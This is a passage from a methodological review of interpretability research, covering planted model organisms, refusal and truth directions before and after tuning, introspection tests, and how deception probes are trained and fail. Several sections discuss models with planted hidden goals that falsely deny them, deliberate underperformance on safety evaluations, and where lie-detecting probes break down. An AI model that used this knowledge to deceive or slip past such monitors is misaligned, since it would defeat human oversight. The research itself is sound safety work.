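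The models were small and the quirks benign, so the particular percentages may not carry over to a large model that conceals something important. The wide spread is more troubling because a tool's score depends on how researchers made the model organism as well as on the tool itself, and most benchmarks use only a few recipes.

### Planted behaviours as positive controls

One good defence of model organisms is that they work as positive controls. A laboratory checks a drug test on a sample known to contain the drug, so a negative result means something is wrong with the test. Interpretability researchers can check their tools on a planted behaviour in the same way. Because they know the right answer, they can count misses, compare tools and discard the ones that fail on easy cases. Szablewski and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as many features, with only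 a few active at once. They found so little signal that they left sparse autoencoders out of their main results. They could not have learned this from a model whose quirks were unknown.

A positive control does not establish how often the tool will detect behaviours that arose in other ways, and this matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability $p$ that a model hides some behaviour, and uses a tool that never raises false alarms and detects a fraction $s$ of such behaviours. If the tool finds nothing, the probability becomes

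$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

With $p$ at 10% and $s$ at 90%, a clean result lowers the probability to about 1%. If $s$ is only 16%, roughly the oracles' accuracy on the distilled students, the probability falls only to 8.5%. Researchers can measure $s$ only on the model organisms they have made. Using a varied set, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend, shows how uncertain that value is, but it can't show that a naturally deceptive model would represent its deception in the same way, or at all.

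### Refusal and truth before and after tuning

Developers also fine-tune the assistants that people use every day. After a base model has learned to predict text, they reward it for certain answers. A typical preference label might favour a refusal over bomb-making instructions, an honest admission over a bluff, or one tone over another. Refusal, honesty and character are therefore at least partly supervised concepts in a finished assistant.

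Researchers can examine the base model as well to find out how much of a concept predates tuning. They can calculate the concept's direction in each model and measure the angle between the two, or fit a probe to one model and use it on the other. They can also add or remove one model's direction in the other and see whether behaviour changes.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the truth directions in the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They found each direction by subtracting the model's average activations for false statements from its average for true ones, and the two directions were very similar. On statements about cities, a probe from the base model was right 95.9% of the time when applied to the tuned model, compared with 94.7% for the tuned model's own probe. Across six sets of statements, the two probes' accuracies never differed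 by more than four percentage points, so the truth direction seems to predate tuning.

The direction may partly represent the word that the model is about to output, because Du and colleagues gave both models four examples labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE" and recorded the activations just before the model labelled a fifth statement. The result still shows that tuning preserved whatever the probe detected.

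Refusal was different. The base and tuned directions had very little in common, and the base direction had little effect in the tuned model:

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Tuned model | 1% | 100% |
| Intermediate model, tuned only on example answers | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

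Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found that models already refuse some harmful requests before chat tuning. The base models they tested refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for the chat versions, while both refused only 3% of harmless ones. In a small Qwen model and in Gemma 2 9B, a refusal direction from the chat model could switch refusal on or off in the base model. Du and colleagues accept that directions transfer from tuned to base models, but found that they mostly fail to transfer from base to tuned. Perhaps tuning builds on an existing mechanism and adds enough to it that the base model's direction no longer controls refusal.

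Base models may not be free of labels, though. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the web has filled with conversations in which an assistant declines to help, so a base model trained on recent text may have learned refusal from examples shaped by another company's labels. Kissane and colleagues therefore tested LLaMA 1 7B, whose training text is older, and found that the evidence did not support the idea that chat tuning merely reinforces an existing mechanism. They acknowledged in *Base LLMs refuse too* that they knew less about the training data of the Gemma and Qwen base models. They also reported that Pythia 12B, another base model, refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt opened by describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often incompetently. Some refusal seems to come from ordinary text, where people also turn down unreasonable requests,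 but the 48% can't be taken as the natural rate.

### Emotion concepts in a tuned model

Sofroniew and colleagues' study of emotion concepts raises the same problem, because they derived their directions from the finished Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reused them on the base model. They state that they did not look for changes in the directions and assumed that the directions kept their meaning. Their results can therefore show that the finished model's emotion directions respond in similar ways in the base model, but they can't rule out that the base model also represents emotions along other directions that the finished model no longer uses.

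The comparison suggests that tuning increased activity along the directions for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and decreased it along those for "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". The shifts were nearly the same for neutral prompts as for emotionally charged ones, with a correlation of 0.90. Sofroniew and colleagues think that training the assistant to avoid both flattery and hostility may have caused these shifts. If so, labels for good conduct changed how strongly the model activates emotion concepts, without anyone needing to label the emotions.

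The directions may also represent only the vocabulary that goes with emotions, rather than the emotions themselves. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested a simple alternative that represents a story by averaging a fixed list of numbers for each of its words, ignoring their order and context. On stories about twelve emotions that avoided naming the emotion, directions built from these averages picked out the right emotion with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Grief, for example, has a recognisable vocabulary even without the word "grief". Anthropic had not released the original stories, so Barenholtz used 709 that another model had written under the same instructions. The result is therefore a test of the method, not an exact comparison with Claude.

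Sofroniew and colleagues had expected word averages to reproduce some of the structure they found, such as the division between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. They also ran a control whose result word averages would not easily reproduce. A user reports feeling great after taking some Tylenol, and only the dose changes. The later layers showed more activity along the "terrified" direction at 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, than at 1,000, so the model must have combined the number with its context. Vocabulary alone could probably explain much of the emotion decoding, but not this result. Barenholtz also leaves aside the steering experiments, which bear on whether the model uses the directions.

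Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for an emotional state that persists in a character even while the character discusses something else. They trained another probe on dialogues that included hidden and unexpressed emotions, and it did far better than chance on held-out dialogues. On ordinary documents, though, it responded weakly, and mostly to passages with no obvious emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues.

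### Reports of injected thoughts

Anthropic's introspection experiments test a model's statements about its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added the direction for a concept such as "dust" to a model's activations and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, and then named the concept. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

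Lindsey tested whether injections simply push the model towards saying yes by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was normally no. The rate of yes answers did not rise. Base models often claimed to detect thoughts that weren't there, so they did no better with injections than without. Post-training therefore seems important. It may have rewarded this kind of answer, but Anthropic's training data is private, so outsiders can't check.

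Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, could investigate further because they used open models. OLMo's developers have released a copy of the 32-billion-parameter version after each stage of training. The base model and the version tuned on example answers could not tell injected trials from normal ones. The ability first appeared after preference training. The researchers then repeated that stage themselves with 5,000 pairs of answers, changing one thing at a time:

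| Training added to the model tuned on example answers | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Standard preference training | +14.4 |
| Preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| Preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Preferred answers only, with no rejected ones | −13.5 |

To learn to detect injected thoughts, the model needs training data that contrasts better and worse answers and correctly labels which is which. The subject of the answers hardly matters. The model still gained the ability when any one subject area was left out, and training on any single area produced at least some of it. The data therefore probably contained no labels for detecting injected thoughts. In that narrow sense the ability is emergent, although it depends on labels of other kinds.

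The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported detecting an injected thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. At the researchers' usual settings, the tuned version had a similar detection rate on injected trials but no false alarms. Macar and colleagues traced part of the mechanism to features that promote the answer "no" and switch off when an injection disturbs earlier layers. This pattern was much weaker in the base model.

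Refusal training seems to suppress such reports, perhaps because it teaches assistants to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from Gemma and used a weaker injection, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which normally denied injections even though its intermediate layers contained a clear signal of them. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial is evidently a poor guide to its activations when training has rewarded denials.

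Macar and colleagues also trained Gemma's answers directly, by learning a single vector to add to its activations. The correct response in training was "yes" and the concept's name after an injection, and "no" otherwise. Detection rose by about 75 percentage points on concepts left out of this training. They interpret the gain as bringing out an ability the model already had, since the same layers remained important. That may be right, but detection was now a supervised concept, so the higher score alone is not evidence of what the model could do before. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, avoided models fine-tuned for the task for this reason.

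In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual here" are true on exactly the same trials, so the results can't show which the model is detecting. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding trials with no injection, in which they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often classed these as injected thoughts. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models could not reliably tell the two apart.

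This is good evidence that the open models detect irregularity in general. The mechanism Macar and colleagues describe is compatible with that, since many different disturbances can switch off the features behind "no". It is unknown whether this also holds for Claude. Singh and colleagues could not repeat Lindsey's experiment, because nobody outside Anthropic can inject anything into Claude's activations. Outsiders also cannot check Claude's training data for examples about inner states, as they can with OLMo's. Lindsey, who had access to the model, compared many versions of Claude but could not say whether the differences between the tuned models came from their pretraining, their post-training or both.

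## How the probe's own training labels decide what it finds

Lindsey's injection experiments could not distinguish between two explanations because both were true on exactly the same trials. A probe's training examples can have the same ambiguity, which then affects every score the probe produces.

To train a probe, a researcher sorts examples into two sets, and an algorithm searches for a direction in the activations that separates them. The algorithm doesn't use the concept's name. In the example of the navigation robot and the dock's lamp, "near" and "lamp visible" give every training image the same label, so training a probe for either is the same calculation and gives the same weights. Only images where the two labels differ can show which one the probe follows.

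Usually the two labels overlap only in part. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how this overlap affects linear probes. They generated sentences from a grammar that controlled four properties, then made two of them, such as positive sentiment and scientific subject matter, coincide increasingly often in the training data. Probes on two language models identified the properties about as well as before until the correlation reached about 0.5, then did worse. This is fairly reassuring when researchers know which properties might get mixed up and can measure them, but with ordinary text or photographs they rarely have a full list of those properties.

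### Examples that differ in more than the concept

Photographs of horses also tend to contain grass, fences and riders. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tried to find out how much of a probe's success comes from such companions of the concept. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 kinds of object. For horses, the procedure was:

1. Train a standard probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
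2. Run it on more images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly marks as containing one.
3. Train a second probe to separate these 50 mistakes from ordinary images without horses.
4. Test both probes on the same new images, half of which do contain horses.

The second probe was trained without any examples of horses. Across the 148 objects, probes of this kind still averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the standard ones and 50% for guessing. The two probes' directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. For comparison, the directions for sinks and toilets had a similarity of 0.44.

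The second probe, trained without a single example of the concept, got about three-quarters of the standard probe's margin over chance, so accuracy is a poor measure of whether a probe has found the concept. The similarity between the two probes' directions is weaker evidence, because some similarity was to be expected. The second probe's positive examples came from the standard probe's mistakes, and both probes used the same negative examples. The second probe may also have learned part of the concept itself, if those mistakes included animals with horse-like legs.

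The choice of dataset also affects what a probe finds. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied methods that explain an image network's outputs using concepts labelled in a separate set of images. Different sets led to very different explanations. They also found that the concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. For example, it is doubtful that a network recognises bedrooms by their lamps if lamps are harder to recognise than bedrooms.

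### Test examples from the same source

Researchers often produce all their examples in one batch and set some aside for testing. Any accidental cue in the batch then appears in both parts, so the held-out score doesn't reveal it.

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) took more care over their training labels than most. To train probes for ambition, envy, investigation and democracy, they had a language model write pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair imitated the structure of the same passage from an old book, but only one expressed the concept. In one pair for ambition, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. The team then used a separate prompt to relabel every example, and kept only the pairs whose members received opposite labels.

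Matching the structure removes many possible cues, but the test examples still came from the same prompts as the training examples. If the generator tends to express ambition through large numbers and deadlines, as in Jake's sentence, a probe that detects numbers and deadlines will pass the test. The team also trained probes on randomised labels, expecting accuracy to fall if the real probes depended on a meaningful link between activations and labels. Accuracy would also fall if the real probes detected deadlines, because randomising the labels breaks their link with every cue.

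A probe can score much lower when its training data comes from a different source than its test data. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and deceptive answers by open models. One type of probe reads the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its last response was deceptive. This type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.41 when trained on other collections of lies, and 0.93 when trained on half of each test set and scored on the other half.

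Each of those probes could use whatever happened to distinguish the honest and deceptive answers in its own dataset, so the 0.93 does not show that the model has a readable representation of deception. Ordinary logistic probes scored only 0.13 to 0.14 on lies in which a model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous, so they usually ranked the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie.

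### Labels the model has already seen or supplied

A researcher may also probe a model on examples that its developers used for tuning. Suppose the robot's team fine-tuned its network on 5,000 near/far images, and the researcher splits the same 5,000 into training and test sets for a probe. The test images are new to the probe but not to the network, which may have memorised their labels. Neural collapse may also have clustered the network's activations for these images more tightly than it would for new ones. The probe's score may therefore be too high even if the network has learned the concept properly. The researcher needs test examples that neither the probe nor the network has trained on, which is hard to guarantee for a language model whose tuning data is private.

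Researchers sometimes use a language model's own answers to label the data for a probe of that model. This can be the right choice for studying lies, because a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Liars' Bench therefore compares an answer with the same model's answers elsewhere. But a probe trained on a model's opinions learns to predict those opinions, so researchers shouldn't describe it as a probe for truth.

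A probe can follow the model's own judgement of an answer even when the probe's labels come from an answer key. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models answer each question several times and picked one correct and one incorrect answer per question. Each model then judged whether its own answers were right. Correctness and self-judgement usually agree, so Lu focused on the exceptions: correct answers that the model judged wrong and incorrect answers that it judged right.

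Lu found a "correctness" direction by subtracting the average activations for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, without using the model's judgements. A direction that measured correctness would score correct answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it endorsed. When Lu applied directions found on mathematics to questions about films, and vice versa, the wrong but endorsed answers scored higher in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. The activations came from before the request for a judgement, so the probe could not simply have detected the model's reply. Lu kept only confident judgements, on questions that the model got right in some attempts and wrong in others, so the result doesn't show how often the model's judgements conflict with correctness in ordinary use.

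### Control tasks and the size of the probe

The best-known check on a probe addresses a different risk, that the probe learns the labelling on its own instead of reading it from the network. Random-weights baselines address part of it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a complementary test in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as singular noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so that "dog" might always count as a verb. Since the network has no reason to represent these tags, a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag. The probe's selectivity is then

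$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 21 points at memorising, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have its small lead because it makes each word's identity easier to read.

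Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, disagreed with the preference for simple probes. They argued that probing should estimate the mutual information between a representation $R$ and a label $T$, and that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. The information is the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the representation. A probe $q$ can only overestimate what remains, so

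$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

where $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average loss on new examples, in bits. Suppose a label has two equally common values, so that $H(T)$ is one bit. A probe with a loss of 0.4 bits reveals at least 0.6 bits of information, and a better one with a loss of 0.2 reveals at least 0.8. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a probe that finds the information in the representation.

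No layer can contain more information about the label than the input does, so Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much a representation adds to a baseline that keeps the word but discards its context. For parts of speech, the representations of BERT, another language model, beat this baseline in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, they beat it in every language tested, but by at most 12%.

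Pimentel and colleagues measure whether the information is present, a task for which a weak probe is poorly suited. Hewitt and Liang instead measure how much a score might depend on the probe's capacity to memorise. A claim about what training did to a network also needs some measure of how easily a probe can extract the information, because the raw input already contains all of it. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that "ease of extraction" still needed a formal definition.

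Selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on a control task with random labels, is an imperfect measure of how much the probe itself learns from its training labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a probe that got 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real one. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, though the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. The paper's explanation is that success on random labels can come partly from the representation. A representation that makes word identity easy to read also makes it easier to memorise a tag for each word, as an earlier comparison of ELMo's layers had suggested.

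The method works better when researchers design the control around a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when researchers patch them in. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another.

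An ordinary control task would not have revealed the problem with the robot's lamp. A linear probe for the lamp would have high selectivity, because brightness is easy to read from the activations and random labels are not. Control tasks can show that the probe depends on something in the network, but the researcher still has to find out what that something is.

### Training a probe to detect deception

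Deception probes matter most here because developers want to use them to monitor deployed models. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on simple examples of instructed honesty and dishonesty, and on role-play. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives the resulting AUROCs as 0.96 to 0.999.

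*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reuses the instruction-based method. The researchers pair a factual statement with two system prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. They insert the statement as the model's reply, so the reply is identical under both prompts. They record activations over all but the reply's last five tokens, so the probe has no access to whether a sentence about blue whales ends in "largest" or "smallest". They then train the probe to predict which prompt the model received.

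The original AUROCs are impressive because the tests look so different from the training examples that a coincidental overlap in wording is unlikely to explain them. But the training label records what the prompt asked for, and the model never chose to lie in any of the training examples. According to Jayabahu, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noted that their probe partly depends on whether a scenario is related to deception.

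Later tests were less favourable. With the original prompts, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets for Gemma 2 9B. The probe reached 0.984 on a game whose instructions tell the model to convince the user of something false, but only 0.374 on questions from the MASK benchmark, which pressure a model to lie about facts it knows. Many of its false alarms were on harmless fiction. In another case, the prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson and permitted it to downplay information. The model truthfully answered a question about software faults in the 737 MAX, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

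*Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in misalignment research, describes similar failures of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes. The probes often gave false positives on sarcasm, games that ask for wrong answers only, characters such as a medieval peasant, and translations of someone else's deceptive line. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, deception or lies. Many failed when the model played characters who deny established facts, and all eight failed at least one of three tests for spurious cues. The paper's new probe passed, though the same team had devised the tests.

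### The lie or the instruction to lie

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* concludes that instruction-based probes detect an intention to deceive, because changing the system prompts affected performance far more than changing the factual statements, which explained only 2.5% of the variance. This result is equally consistent with a probe that detects only the instruction, since a new prompt changes both what the model has been told and what it may intend.

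Jayabahu set out when the two readings can be separated. Consider situations in which one prompt asks for honesty and the other for a lie, with each used equally often. If the model lies at rate $d_{\text{honest}}$ under the first and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ under the second, the labels "told to lie" and "actually lying" agree on a fraction

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

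of trials. A perfectly obedient model gives $\gamma = 1$, and no quantity of data from it can distinguish the labels. In one of Jayabahu's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest prompt and 68.8% under the deceptive one. That gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.785, so the labels disagreed on roughly a fifth of the trials, which could serve as a test.

Jayabahu then removed lying from the test. In a simple game, the model knows a secret bit (0 or 1) and a prompt tells it to be honest or deceptive about it, but the inserted reply mentions no value and so can't be false. Probes still distinguished the two prompts, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.95 on new games and new wordings. When the test examples shared games with the training examples, the AUROCs were 0.989 to 1.000, although those probes also had more training data. The instruction alone is therefore enough for a high score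 in this setting. Jayabahu also tested whether such probes could pick out the actual lies among the model's own replies to deceptive instructions. Only two of the five wordings left enough cases to test, and the AUROCs of 0.607 and 0.080 are too inconsistent to show whether they could.

The same work offers a possible explanation for scores below chance. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards for telling the secret bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival, until it lied to the rival every time. On ally trials, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials can't learn to tell them apart. On rival trials they are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of $a$ for the truth has an AUROC of exactly $1 - a$ for the required answer. The probe trained only on ally trials scored 0.006 for the truth on rival trials in the final layer. A probe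 trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

That second probe had about twice as much training data, including labelled lies, which nobody would have for a model they had not yet caught lying. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have been reading a stored copy of it. Jayabahu partly addressed this with a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. In that version, probes trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 of an instructed Gemma model and reached 1.000 only in later layers. These results don't show that the 0.374 on MASK has the same cause, and Jayabahu doesn't claim that it does. But a score below chance doesn't by itself show that a model has lost or hidden the truth.

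Another approach is to label examples by what the model does. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and had a second model judge whether each response was honest. Probes trained on instructed deception reached a best AUROC of 0.918 on these spontaneous cases. Probes trained on the spontaneous cases reached 0.981 on new ones and 0.999 on instructed deception.

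Much therefore carries over from instructed to spontaneous deception, at least in this model, though it may have helped that one language model wrote the prompts for both settings. Finer distinctions carried over badly. When a probe trained on instructed examples sorted spontaneous responses into fabrication, omission and honesty, it recognised 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions. Luikham suggests that the judge's noisier labels may have made the spontaneous probes rely less on features specific to one setting.

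*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports some of the best results for deception probes, on models with planted hidden goals. When these models falsely denied their goals to users on an "enterprise tier", the probes identified the denials with an AUROC of 99.7% and caught 94% of them at a 2% false-alarm rate. On a "free tier", the AUROC was 75% and the probes caught only 2% of the denials. The researchers argue that the probe may be working correctly there, because the model doesn't necessarily believe that it has the goal in that context. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour in the prompt, the AUROC rose to 93%. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes the probe hard to evaluate, because we can't tell whether a low score is a miss without knowing what the model believes, and the probe was supposed to help us find that out.

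Some probes can't be reading the deceiver's intentions, because the activations they use come from a different model. *AgentDecept* tested its falsification probe on runs by Google's Gemini, but took the activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the records of those runs afterwards. GLM wasn't deceiving anyone, so the probe must depend on how a model represents deceptive behaviour when reading about it. That may be adequate for checking transcripts, but it provides little evidence about a deceptive state inside Gemini.

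According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), pairs of honest and deceptive instructions were still the standard training data for deception probes in November 2026. To detect false denials of knowledge, the paper instead compares questions whose answers the model knows with questions that nobody can answer, and measures the difference in activations while the model processes a prewritten denial. The labels then record whether the model knows the answer, which is closer to what makes such a denial a lie.

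## Choosing layers, features and examples after seeing the results

A probing study with good labels can still involve double dipping in the original sense. A language model has dozens of layers, and a sparse autoencoder trained on one of them may have many thousands of features. Researchers commonly test them all and report the best. If they score the best one on the same examples they used to pick it, they repeat the mistake that brain-imaging researchers made with voxels.

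### The best of 32 useless layers

Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which carries any information about the concept, and a researcher tests one probe per layer on the same 200 examples. Each probe is right half the time on average, and its accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{200}} \approx 3.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The best layer should therefore score about 57% (50 + 2.07 × 3.5). If the researcher tested that layer as though it were the only one, the result would look significant, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.02.

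Real layers are far from independent. Each layer usually makes a modest change to the activations it receives, so probes on neighbouring layers tend to get the same examples wrong. If every pair of layers had accuracies that correlated at $r$, the expected best score would be

$$50 + 2.07\sqrt{1-r}\times 3.5$$

With $r$ at 0.8 this is about 53%. Noise that the layers share can raise or lower all their scores together, but it averages out to zero over repeated experiments. Only the noise that differs between layers can affect which layer the researcher selects.

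### The best of 16,384 useless features

A sparse autoencoder gives chance many more opportunities. Suppose it has 16,384 features, and the researcher scores each one by how well it separates 100 positive texts from 100 negative ones. For a useless feature whose values are never tied, the AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1n_0}} = \sqrt{\frac{201}{120{,}000}} \approx 0.041$$

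where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of positive and negative texts. The largest of 16,384 independent draws lies about 4 standard deviations above the mean, so the best feature should have an AUROC near 0.66. A researcher could easily mistake that for a weak but real detector.

Correlation between features lowers the expected best AUROC only a little, because the expected maximum grows very slowly with the number of candidates. If the 16,384 features behaved like only 1,000 independent ones, the best AUROC would still be about 0.63. Adding examples lowers it much more. With 1,000 texts per class, the best AUROC among all 16,384 features would be about 0.55.

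Sparsity also limits how high a feature can score. A feature that is active on only 10 of the 200 texts can't exceed 0.55, even if all 10 are positive, because the other 190 texts are tied at zero. The figure of 0.66 therefore applies to features that are active fairly often.

### Selecting on one set and scoring on another

The remedy is to choose on one set of examples and score on another. In the 32-layer example, the researcher could choose the layer on 100 of the examples and test it on the other 100. Smaller sets are noisier, so the chosen layer would score about 60% on the examples used to choose it, but it would average 50% on the others. The best of the 16,384 features would fall from about 0.73 on the half of the texts used to choose it to 0.50 on the other half.

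Cross-validation avoids wasting data, as long as the researcher chooses again in each fold, which is called nested selection. The researcher may end up choosing different layers in different folds. The average score then measures the whole procedure of training, choosing and testing, and is only weak evidence about any particular layer.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured what happens without this precaution. They probed six models trained on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. For each model and task they chose a layer $\hat{s}$ on validation data, then compared its test score $M_{\hat{s}}$ with the best test score of any layer:

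$$\pi = \max_s M_s^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat{s}}^{\text{test}}$$

The difference averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191 in one case. Only part of it is inflation, because a layer chosen using validation data can really be worse, especially when the validation and test recordings come from different people. Some of these test sets contained recordings from only two or four people.

How the layer was chosen also affected the evidence for a common claim that a model's inner layers contain more usable information than its output layer. If researchers choose the layer with the best test score, that layer can never score worse than the output layer, because the output layer is one of the candidates. When Jeon and colleagues chose the layer on validation data instead, the output layer scored higher in 9 of 36 cases.

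In other studies the bias is small. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that choosing the layer on held-out data lowered the average score by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The researchers checked because in preliminary runs they had taken the best of every fourth layer. Deeper models therefore had more layers to choose from and more chances of a high score by luck, which could be mistaken for a benefit of scale. They then probed twelve layers in every model, and their conclusions about scale still held.

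Sometimes the bias works against the researchers' conclusion. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tests whether probes for underspecified questions transfer to new subjects, and reports that some transfer poorly. Picking the best layer for each new subject can only raise the transfer scores, so it can't explain why some are low. The paper treats these scores as optimistic upper bounds.

An unbiased score does not by itself show where in a network a concept resides, because several layers may score about equally well. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a range of layers alongside each peak. For one of its five targets, the range covers nearly the whole network, and the paper makes no claim about depth for that target.

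The choice of setting can change a conclusion even when noise has little effect. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) injected a disturbance into a model's activations and compared how often a probe and the model's own answers located it correctly. At one fixed setting, the probe was right 83.1% of the time and the model 37.7%, which might suggest that the model knows much more than it can report. But with an injection setting chosen to suit the model's answers, the model was right 89.6% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that they picked their main fixed setting after examining the full range.

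Nested selection also doesn't help when a probe can score well by using a shortcut. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on each layer of a robot-control model to predict how much of a task remained. After seeing the results, they chose layer 0 for several later experiments. The probe there had an $R^2$ of 0.95, so selection noise probably mattered little. But when they changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, the probe's prediction hardly changed. It apparently depended on the camera images, not the instruction. Selecting the layer on new, ordinary demonstrations would have led to the same choice.

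### Correcting the p-value instead

Splitting the data is impossible when there is only one example, such as a single brain scan on which a network has highlighted a region. The highlighting might come from a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influenced the network's output, or from an attention map, which shows how heavily a transformer network weighted each part of the image. An ordinary test of whether the highlighted region looks unusual is biased, because the same pixels determined which region was highlighted. Correcting for every region that could have been highlighted is impractical, since an image with $n$ pixels has $2^n$ possible regions.

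Selective inference corrects the p-value for the choice the researcher actually made. Suppose a researcher tests a difference only if it exceeds two standard errors in either direction, and then finds a difference of 2.1 standard errors. The ordinary p-value is 0.036. Noise alone exceeds two standard errors 4.55% of the time and 2.1 standard errors 3.57% of the time. The selective p-value is the share of noise results passing the threshold that are at least this extreme, which is 3.57/4.55, or 0.79.

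For a highlighted region, the equivalent is

$$p_{\text{selective}} = P\big(|Z| \ge |z_{\text{obs}}| \;\big|\; Z \in \mathcal{Z}\big)$$

Here $Z$ is the standardised difference in brightness under the null hypothesis, $z_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed difference, and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of differences at which the network would still highlight the same region. Finding $\mathcal{Z}$ is the hard part. The method varies only this difference in the image and determines which values leave the highlighted region unchanged.

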